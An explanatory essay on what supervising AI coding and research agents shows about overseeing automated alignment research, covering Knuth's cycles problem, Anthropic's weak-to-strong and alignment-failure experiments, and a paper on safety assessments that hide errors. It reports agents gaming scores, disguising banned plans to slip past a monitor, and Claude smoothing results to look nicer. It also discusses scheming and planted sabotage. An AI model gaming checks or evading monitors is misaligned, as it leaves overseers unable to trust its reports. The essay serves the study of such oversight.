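# What supervising AI coding and research agents shows about managing AI researchers

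## Supervising an AI agent, and the comparison with managing people

An AI agent is a language model that receives a goal and a set of tools and then takes many steps on its own, such as running commands, editing files and launching experiments. The programmer Simon Willison defines the term in *What is agentic engineering?*: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An ordinary program, which Willison calls a harness in *How coding agents work*, sends the model the person's request and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model selects, returns the output, and repeats until the model stops. A tool that only completes the line a programmer is typing is not an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) used this distinction in choosing 17 developers to interview.

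The person who sets the agent's task, watches or checks the work and answers for the result is its supervisor. Much of the job is verification, which means establishing that a piece of work is correct by running tests, reading it, repeating the experiment or proving the result. These methods differ a good deal in strength. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, although a test catches only the faults that somebody thought to test for. (Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so their habits may not be everyone's.)

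Software developers and scientists now give whole tasks to AI agents and check the results, which makes them the first people to manage AI workers. Some AI researchers also want agents to do research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The experience of developers and scientists so far is the closest thing to evidence on how that would go.

### Two tasks from instruction to accepted result

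Mitchell Hashimoto (2025), in *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature*, published every agent session he used to add one feature to Ghostty, his terminal program (the window in which programmers type commands). He wanted Mac users to see a small notice when an update was ready, without a new window interrupting their work. He first read the update library's documentation. He had a rough idea of how the update mechanism would work but only a vague idea of how the notice should look, which he says is not his area of expertise. He therefore began by asking the agent to plan the visual part without writing code. He approved the plan, and the agent built a notice with the right general shape but the wrong spacing and colours.

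It also had a bug that made the notice disappear when the user had several tabs open. The agent failed to fix this, so Hashimoto tidied up the code, which forced him to understand it. He then wrote four more prompts, moving from a vague complaint to specific changes in specific files. They all failed, and he could not solve the problem either. He changed the goal so that the notice would sit in the bottom corner in the troublesome window styles, and the agent did that well.

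He wrote a skeleton of empty functions for the part behind the display and let the agent fill them in. The code worked, but he threw it away because it tangled separate concerns. He restructured the underlying data model by hand and had the agent build on it again. Near the end he asked the agent what he might have missed. It listed some real problems, but while fixing them it started a sweeping change that he had to stop and reverse. He then reviewed everything himself and merged it into the shared code. The feature took 16 sessions, $15.98 in model fees and about eight hours, an estimate he calls generous.

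Small jobs can go much faster. In *Adding a new content type to my blog-to-newsletter tool*, Willison got a correct pull request (a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the shared code) from one short prompt. In that prompt, he pointed the agent to existing code to imitate and told it to run the tool and compare the output with his blog's homepage.

The research task comes from *Claude's Cycles*, by the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026). In a grid of m × m × m points, three one-way arrows leave every point, one for each coordinate. Each arrow raises its coordinate by one, wrapping round to zero at the edge. The aim is to find a rule that works for all m above 2 and sorts the arrows into three sets, each forming a single closed tour through every point. Knuth had spent several weeks on the problem and had an answer for m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found answers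 by experiment for m from 4 to 16, but nobody had a general rule.

Stappers gave the problem, in Knuth's exact words, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to record the result of every program in a plan file before starting the next. Claude ran 31 explorations in about an hour. Simple formulas failed, and a brute-force search was too slow. At the 15th exploration, Claude found a useful way to slice the grid into layers. Randomised searches then found solutions for particular sizes, but no general pattern. After the 25th, Claude noted that such searches could not give a construction and that the problem needed "pure math". At the 30th, it returned to a solution from the 20th and found that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. This gave a short program that produced correct tours for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

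Stappers, the supervisor, had to restart Claude when it stopped on random errors, which lost some earlier results. He also had to remind it repeatedly to keep its notes.

The result had been checked for only five odd values of m, so people took three more steps before accepting it. Stappers ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101 and found no failures. Knuth wrote a proof, and Kim Morrison then translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. On even m, Claude got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own programs properly, and Stappers called off the search. Others finished that case within about a week. Ho Boon Suan used GPT-5.3-codex to find a rule for even m from 8 upwards, then got a 14-page proof from GPT-5.4 Pro. He did not have to edit the proof, and Knuth calls it apparently flawless.

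### Human supervisory control

Long before language models, engineers had described the job Hashimoto and Stappers were doing. Thomas Sheridan studied how people direct automated systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, and called this human supervisory control. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarises his account, in which the supervisor goes through five stages.

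- Plan: the supervisor learns what the system can do and settles the goal, the constraints and the overall strategy. Hashimoto did this when he read up on the update library before opening any AI tool.
- Teach: the supervisor turns the plan into instructions for the machine, as Stappers did with his prompt and his rule about notes.
- Monitor: the supervisor observes the machine at work and judges whether it is on course.
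- Intervene: the supervisor revises the instructions or takes more direct control. Hashimoto did both, the first over the disappearing notice and the second when he rebuilt the data model by hand.
- Learn: after a satisfactory result, the supervisor goes back over what happened in order to plan better next time. Hashimoto rebuilt that data model because experience had taught him that agents do better on top of a clean one.

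A short loop runs from intervening back to teaching within a task, and a longer one runs through learning to the next plan.

Sheridan's account does not fit AI agents exactly. His machines mostly carried out goals and instructions that a person had spelled out, whereas an agent works out for itself how to reach the goal. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers at work and identified seven stages, partly because the developers treated reviewing finished work as a separate job, while Sheridan had counted it as monitoring. The distinction hardly matters for an autopilot, because it is easy to check whether the aircraft is holding its altitude. With an agent, much of the difficulty is in the final review, and how hard that review is depends on the task.

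### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success on which experts agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper's findings imply, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether somebody has done it well.

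Knuth's story contains both kinds. Whether Claude's rule gives three full tours for a particular m is crisp, because running the program settles it, but whether it is the nicest such rule is fuzzy. Knuth worked out that exactly 760 rules of the same general form hold for all odd m above 1, and he looked at several without finding one he thought nicer. Within days Maximilian Reitbauer produced a rule that is probably the simplest possible to compute, and Knuth found it at number 369 on his own list. Knuth adds that it may not have the simplest proof, so which rule is nicest still depends on what one wants from a rule.

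Bowkis and colleagues call a task "hard to supervise" only when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that this medium carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give it up. Fuzziness alone does not make a task hard to supervise, since anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down the criteria.

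Crisp tasks also tend to contain fuzzy ones. Hashimoto's discarded code met the crisp requirement that it work, but it wasn't a sensible way to build the thing, which is a fuzzier judgment. In alignment research, an agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret each transcript, and those choices affect what people later conclude from the results.

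### How far the comparison with management holds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to build a superintelligent system safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that AI labour could speed up the building of such systems while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labour. He would therefore aim first for AI systems that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Following Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", from "minimum viable product". If the plan succeeds, these systems will be at least as good at the research as the people supervising them.

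Carlsmith thinks people could still be involved by evaluating the work as it appears and stepping in only when they find a problem. Bowkis and colleagues sketch a late stage of automation in which people judge finished research, steer at a high level and allocate resources. They compare this role to a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

Many human managers already supervise work they cannot do themselves. A hospital director who cannot perform surgery relies partly on things outside the work itself, such as the surgeon's record and the damage that cutting corners would do to his career. She can also ask a second surgeon who has no particular reason to make the same mistake.

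AI agents are less independent of one another than employees are. A supervisor can copy a good agent as often as the computing budget allows, but the copies share the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model behaves) and so are likely to share its flaws. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one agent writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten independent findings would suggest a low risk, but if all ten papers rely on the same doubtful assumption, the risk is much higher than it looks. Checking with a different company's model helps somewhat. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who guided Claude through a calculation in particle theory, had GPT and Gemini check its work. The models caught each other's errors, but he still found a few places where all three had missed terms.

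An agent has no career or reputation to protect either. Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's rules forbid it because a language model cannot take responsibility. He thought this was a good point, and he wrote in the acknowledgments that he is fully responsible for the paper.

Unlike a manager with an employee, the supervisor of an AI agent can try to rerun its work to see whether the result is the same, or to look at what happens inside it. Carlsmith recommends evaluating the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself, through experiments on how a model generalizes from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and through techniques that expose its internal workings.

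### Three ways of exceeding a supervisor

Talk of agents that surpass the people in charge often runs together volume and speed, breadth of knowledge, and judgement.

Agents already work faster than people and produce more. Schwartz finished a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. Standard cross-checks took Claude about five minutes, where a student might have needed two weeks for each.

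AI agents often have broader knowledge than their supervisors. Hashimoto's agent wrote interface code in an area he does not claim to know well. Claude knew which standard checks Schwartz meant even when he was, in his words, "brief and rude". A supervisor can know their own specialty better than the agent and still know less about the neighbouring fields a project touches.

Judgement covers which question is worth asking, which checks a result needs, and whether something that looks right is right. Schwartz's judgement was much better than Claude's. The draft's central formula was wrong because Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. Claude could not find the mistake. Schwartz also missed it at first and needed hours to confirm it, but Claude then corrected it after two sentences of instruction. Claude also dropped part of an uncertainty estimate because it looked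 too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nice. Schwartz was using Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. He chose the problem, which was of the kind he gives second-year graduate students, because he could check every step.

An agent therefore overtakes its supervisor in different respects at different times. The order can vary between people, since an agent may have better judgement than a novice and worse judgement than an expert on the same task. A supervisor who lacks time can check a sample, and one who lacks knowledge can ask a colleague, but a supervisor with poorer judgement than the agent may not know which part to ask about.

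People disagree about what supervising agents from 2024 to 2026 shows about directing AI researchers, especially those meant to work on alignment. One view, close to Carlsmith's, is that delegation will work wherever people can score the results, and that they can extend their trust in steps from there. Bowkis and colleagues expect instead that checking will remove only the errors supervisors can see. Others think agents still lack the judgement to work without direction, and Schwartz's two weeks with Claude are a fair example of what they mean.

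## The view that delegation will work when results can be scored and trust is built in steps

The case for delegation starts from the claim that judging research takes much less effort than producing it. If that is right, people can have AI agents produce the research and spend their own limited time judging it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for the claim in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), using examples from several fields. Finding a mathematical proof may take years, but a computer can check a formal one mechanically. Football spectators can tell who is winning, though few of them could play. Shoppers compare phones they could never build, and companies assess employees in a small fraction of the time the work took.

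Academic research is his hardest example. He admits that people judge it badly, but he still finds some signal in their judgments. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, and reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would still agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% is a little less impressive than it looks. But it is well above chance, and reviewing takes about a hundredth of the time that writing does.

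Leike does not think these examples prove that alignment research is easy to judge, but he adds an argument that is harder to answer. If people could not tell good alignment research from bad, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to rediscover the solution on its own. Human research would then be stuck too, with or without AI.

He grants some exceptions. Nobody can tell by looking at encrypted data whether it is a picture of a dog. Deliberate sabotage is also much harder to catch than an honest mistake. A model writing training code could plant a hidden flaw by controlling the random numbers, and a reviewer who had never heard of that trick would miss it. If the code is too risky to run before somebody has read it, rewriting it from scratch may be quicker than finding the flaw. So the principle works best when the agent is trying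 to do the job.

### The plan for a first automated researcher

Under Leike's plan, people need only build an AI system that speeds up alignment research, the "alignment MVP" that Carlsmith later took up, rather than solve alignment for all future systems. The system can have flaws, because people can discard any work they can't evaluate. In 2022 Leike also expected it to be easy to contain, since it would not need the internet, long-term memory or permission to run arbitrary code. Some of that safety margin is already gone, since the agents in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, described below, searched the web, wrote and ran their own training programs, and kept memory files.

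In July 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned the plan into a programme. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then running it at great scale to align stronger systems. OpenAI gave the new team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured. The team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside models, and train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

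Leike has since moved to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he says the job is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as human researchers, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He thinks they will be able to follow the model's work because alignment research is their own field. He concedes that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and that his colleagues made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. He suggests working around this by using the scores that already exist in several parts of the field, and having people write and refine marking schemes for others.

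### From work people can grade to work they cannot

Some work will still have no usable score, and Leike was wary of such work in 2022. He wanted people to avoid "flying blind", by which he meant relying on a model's good behaviour carrying over from work they check to work they don't. He preferred that AI assistants help people evaluate increasingly hard tasks, and that every system always face some chance of being checked.

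Josh Clymer is more willing to let trust carry over. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), he answers a worry he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, both critics of the plan to automate safety research. The worry is that people want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so if they train the AI on their own confused judgement, they may get the same confusion back in a more polished form.

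Clymer proposes grading how an agent arrives at its beliefs. Human graders would check whether it changes its mind in proportion to the evidence and spots the uncertainties that matter. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student-loan policy affects university enrolment, rather than ones like whether to legalise guns, so that the agent does not learn to please them. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways and put important questions to all of them as a panel.

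If this training succeeds and the agents weigh evidence and report their findings as well as the best human experts, asking the agents is no worse than asking the experts. The agents can also do many months' worth of research on a single question. People could test whether the agents are this good before relying on them. Clymer suggests training them only on data through 2020 and seeing whether they make the main discoveries of the following years. Agents that passed could move from work that is easy to grade to work that is hard to grade.

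Clymer himself says this follows only under two conditions. The agents must not start out "egregiously misaligned", for instance by chasing high marks or power while appearing to do honest work. They must also stay aligned as the research gets harder. He does not expect either condition to hold automatically, and he says developers would still need research that can rule out an agent that is pretending to be aligned. For the second condition, he suggests that agents watch one another for signs of drift and correct it, or tell people when they can't.

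A critic in the comments replied that any agent trained to look honest will look honest, and that most agents will have muddled goals somewhere between sincere and scheming. Clymer answered that human researchers have muddled goals too, and that human institutions tend to correct themselves given time. Human institutions do tend to do this, but people have a long record of how human goals go wrong and hardly any record for AI agents. Comparing the agents with experts shows at most how good they are when people start trusting them, not whether they will stay that way.

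### April 2026: a strong model with a weak teacher

Researchers can test a small version of this problem, in which the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. They train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, many of which are wrong. The strong model might reproduce those errors, but ideally it would do as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Researchers call this problem weak-to-strong supervision, with the weak model standing in for people and the strong one for a future AI system.

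Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Leike is one of the authors. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was one with four billion. On the main task, the student had to say which of two chatbot replies was better. The team scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

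PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

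Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. An agent could submit predictions to a separate server and get a PGR back. The agents also shared a forum and a code store. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the student model or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents focused on a few ideas and progressed much more slowly, although they still reached nearly three times the human score. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps also made the agents perform worse, because they started full training runs before running a small test of whether an idea made sense.

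The agents also gamed the score. On a set of mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On a set of programming problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, although the task was to learn to judge them. Others trained the same method many times and kept the luckiest result, or worked out some of the hidden answers by watching how the score changed between submissions. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

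This makes 0.97 the least informative of the agents' scores. Wen and colleagues point out that unlimited scoring made their test data more like practice data. Better evidence comes from applying two of the agents' ideas to the mathematics and programming data, with only their settings changed. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the programming score of the human-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming, because it relied heavily on the student model's existing knowledge, which was much weaker for code.

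The researchers then tried one of the top ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, at full scale on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each kind of example, combines that estimate with the student's own first guess to correct the labels, trains the student on them, and repeats. On Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The model's first guesses on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they used too simple a method to elicit those guesses, but they also say that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

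That disappointment matters for the larger plan because one possible way to move from work people can grade to work they can't depends on methods that transfer. Anthropic says that weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains could help train agents for fuzzier work, such as scoping a research project.

### August 2026: ten alignment failures

Anthropic itself says the April problem was unusually tidy. The next experiment dealt with misbehaviour that developers already try to train out of their models. Anthropic had tried something similar on a smaller scale in March. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, writes many more, and works out how to retrain the model on them. The agent cut one Qwen model's failure rate on an outside test of sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) from 68% to 42%. The gain was much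 smaller with a Llama model, because the agent had to fill 85% of the training data with ordinary material to stop the model forgetting other skills.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, worked on ten kinds of failure. For each, they chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve and three to five public benchmarks (standard scored tests). On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

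Four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, picked a method and wrote a short paper describing it before getting any results, so that it could not invent the reasoning afterwards. One Claude monitor then checked that the code used no benchmark data or output from a stronger model, and another checked that the paper matched the code. The agent had about 30 minutes of training time on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the outcome.

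The table lists the best method's result for each failure. For the seven failures where human researchers also proposed ideas, it gives the number of those ideas and how many hours the agents took to beat the best one.

| Failure | Gap closed by agents | Human ideas | Hours to pass the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception: stating what it privately knows is false | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
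| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks: helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias: letting a person's group shape the text | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation: revealing personal information | 57% | none | – |
| Power seeking: harmful acts for needless advantage | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination: claims the source does not support | 40% | none | – |
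| Concealing uncertainty: answering confidently without knowing | 39% | none | – |
| Sycophancy: giving way to the user's belief | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. All had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas, but the ideas had to be their own. The team then trained models using the 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

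Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could try something, see the score and try again, while the people had one attempt and never saw a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards. The strict scoring rule probably hurt the human ideas too, since neglecting a single benchmark brought the total to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact enough to count.

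In its post on the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against 20% for human researchers, but the 85% averages only the best method from each run, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' result, and the agents' best method beat it by about a fifth.

In a further test, the team started 30 new runs, each from an idea a person had suggested, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need experienced researchers to direct them, at least on these problems. But all the agents had read the same published research, so people had already given them much of their direction.

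### How far the August results carry over

To check whether the methods had really changed the models, the team hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The cleanest evidence comes from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, because the team used the hidden scores, but not Petri's, to choose which method to test further. In Petri, an auditor model invents awkward situations and converses with the model under test, and a judge model rates the tested model's worst behavior. The retrained models did better on almost every failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so it may share some blind spots with the agents' own Claude model.

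The methods also worked when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though this is a modest range, from models of 2 to 7 billion weights up to 14 billion at most. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to other tests, which is a strong argument for using several benchmarks.

The improvements came with a drop in instruction-following in all ten of the winning models, and the drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But with samples this small, the check could only detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. They say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

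Cheating appeared rarer than in April. A Claude monitor read the record of every attempt and flagged 39 of 1,601. Most of these resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Others built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. One flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write such plans down in its reasoning, but Anthropic does not assume that later models will.

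The team also tried a weaker agent on a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the agent was improving the model on the same kind of audit used for this comparison, and the audit covered only these ten failures. Chen and colleagues say the result does not measure alignment overall, and none of their experiments tested whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks.

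### What was left for the supervisors

In both experiments people chose the problem and built the score, which took considerable skill. Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty in the programming data, so that an agent could not guess which answers were right from difficulty alone. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, looking for wrong labels and for cases where the model had misunderstood the question. The $18,000 in April covered computing and model fees but none of this labour.

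Supervisors in both experiments also had to make sure the scores could be trusted. In April, they caught agents using tricks nobody had foreseen, then tested ideas on fresh data. By August, other copies of Claude did much of the monitoring, while people decided what the monitors should look for and what to hide from the agents. In Sheridan's terms, people had shifted from monitoring towards planning.

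Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations. They also say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. This is the most direct support for Leike's principle in either study, though it is their own impression and they did not time themselves. They expect verification to get harder. They think agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people cannot easily verify, so they suggest also training agents to be understandable.

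Anthropic staff and members of its fellowship programme ran both experiments, using Anthropic's models as the researchers and, in August, also as the monitors and judges. They reported much that was unfavourable to those models, including the failed trial on Sonnet 4 and the drop in instruction-following. They have also released their code, so other groups can check the results.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, without relying on a fallible person. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that automated research is dangerous where human judgement is flawed, and they limit their own claims to tasks with public benchmarks or automated audits. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which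 makes each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

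## The view that the errors left over will be those supervisors cannot see

Every failure in Anthropic's August experiment had a benchmark. The question a company faces at the end of its safety research, whether its next model is safe to release, has none. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, think automated alignment research could go badly wrong at that point. In their May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could build a convincing but false case for a dangerous model's safety even if none of them meant to deceive anyone. (Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning superintelligence, which he co-founded, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him.)

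### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a chain in which each agent helps human researchers align the next, and people hand over more of the work each time. The hope is that each agent will be only a little more capable than the last, so the older one can still do the research needed to align the newer.

At every link, somebody has to decide whether to release the next agent. To decide, they need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, which excludes merely gaming a test. The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report, a collection of experimental results or one person's judgement. To justify a release, it has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that if a company puts the risk at 2% for each of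 many models, about 2% of them are scheming. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people could judge that research well enough to assess the agent after it.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that an assessment could look sound but contain a serious mistake, so that the company confidently releases a misaligned model. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent could already be scheming and sabotage the work, or nobody could find a way to align the next model, in which case the researchers would know they had failed and could stop.

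They expect such mistakes because an assessment depends on fuzzy judgements that people make badly. Researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements taken inside the model, or weaker models they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the substitutes reveal about the real model and combine many uncertain findings into one estimate. Steering the research requires similar judgements about which directions are worth funding and whether the whole body of work is broad enough.

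Other sciences have coped with poor judgement by iterating. Physicists built on one another's hypotheses, found that some were wrong, and revised them. This works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues think it works even less well in alignment, because people would discover that an assessment was overconfident by releasing a misaligned AI.

### How approval selects for hidden errors

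Developers train agents partly on people's judgement of their work. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can see 80. The reviewers mark the papers down for these errors, and training removes 75 of them. Reviewers now find five errors instead of 80 and reasonably conclude that the agent has improved. It has, but they cannot see 20 of the 25 errors that remain. Further training may add to the 20, because a paper gets a better mark when a hidden error makes its result look stronger.

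Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and it is one of five reasons they give for expecting an agent's errors to be harder to find than a person's. Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues claim that training optimises an agent's work for approval more thoroughly.

Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model taking it. A reviewer who thought to check the file name could fix this in seconds. A subtler leak is harder to fix. Models can sometimes tell from small clues who wrote a text, so a model might recognise from a test's style that an AI agent wrote it, and few reviewers would check for that.

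People may be unable to find the mistakes in some arguments, however long they spend on them. For example, a method for aligning superintelligence might use concepts that people do not have, or rules of thumb that an agent has drawn from vast amounts of data.

The other two reasons concern the research as a whole. First, agents produce a lot of it, so there are more errors in total, more pressure on reviewers to read quickly, and more ways for one result to depend on another without anyone noticing. Second, copies of one agent tend to share its flaws.

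Bowkis and colleagues base these conclusions on reasoning, not on a count of the errors that reviewers miss. They acknowledge that many of the false claims and gamed tests researchers find in today's models are fairly easy to catch. In Anthropic's April experiment, for example, the agents' tricks surprised the team, but the team caught them. However, the team could compare the agents' results with hidden correct answers, and nobody has such answers for a safety assessment.

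Errors could also spread from one study to the next. People currently devise the scores that agents try to raise, such as the performance gap recovered. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start proposing scores of their own. An unnoticed flaw in one of these would affect every later study that used it.

### Ten passed tests

The errors discussed so far are wrong results, which Bowkis and colleagues call output-level failures. They think an assessment can also go wrong because someone combined the results wrongly, even when each result is right within its stated uncertainty. They call this an aggregation-level failure. Their example is an agent that writes ten papers that all rely on the same doubtful assumption. They give no numbers for it, but some invented ones show how large the effect can be.

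Take ten tests of a new system. Each test passes with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is not. Before the tests, safe and unsafe are equally likely. The system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, which is 3:

odds = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw, and that flawed tests pass 90% of the time whether or not the system is safe. A safe system passes all ten with the same probability as before, because the flaw makes no difference to it:

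P(ten passes if safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.3487

An unsafe system can pass all ten in two ways. The tests may be sound (probability 0.9) and the system very lucky, or the tests may be flawed (probability 0.1):

P(ten passes if unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.034868 ≈ 0.0349

odds = 0.3487 ÷ 0.0349 ≈ 10 to 1

The chance that the system is unsafe has gone from about 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 11. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the tests are flawed, so running more of them hardly helps. Even after a thousand passes, the odds that the system is safe stay at 10 to 1, which is one divided by the chance of the flaw. If the flaw makes the tests pass every time, the odds are only about 4 to 1, because a perfect record is then partly a sign that the tests are broken.

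| What connects the ten tests | Odds of safety after ten passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing: they are independent | 59,049 to 1 |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw | about 100 to 1 |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | about 10 to 1 |
| 30% chance of a shared flaw | about 3 to 1 |
| Two groups of five, each with its own separate 10% chance of a flaw | about 93 to 1 |

The last row shows why variety matters more than volume. The same ten tests are about nine times as convincing when they come from two groups that can't fail for the same reason. Automated research makes it easy to produce more studies, but those studies aren't necessarily independent of one another.

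The table also shows how much depends on the chance of a shared flaw, which in practice somebody has to guess. A cautious company could guess high to avoid overconfidence, but it would then learn very little from a thousand more papers by the same agent.

Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents, to biases that human reviewers share, and to methods and assumptions used across a whole field. Some links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others are harder to see, because three results can be unrelated in pairs and still depend on one another if any two of them together determine the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time.

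An agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, so that people have less to combine, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues see more promise in borrowing from forecasting and from safety engineering, where specialists use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how each piece of evidence depends on the others. These help only with the dependencies that somebody has thought to include.

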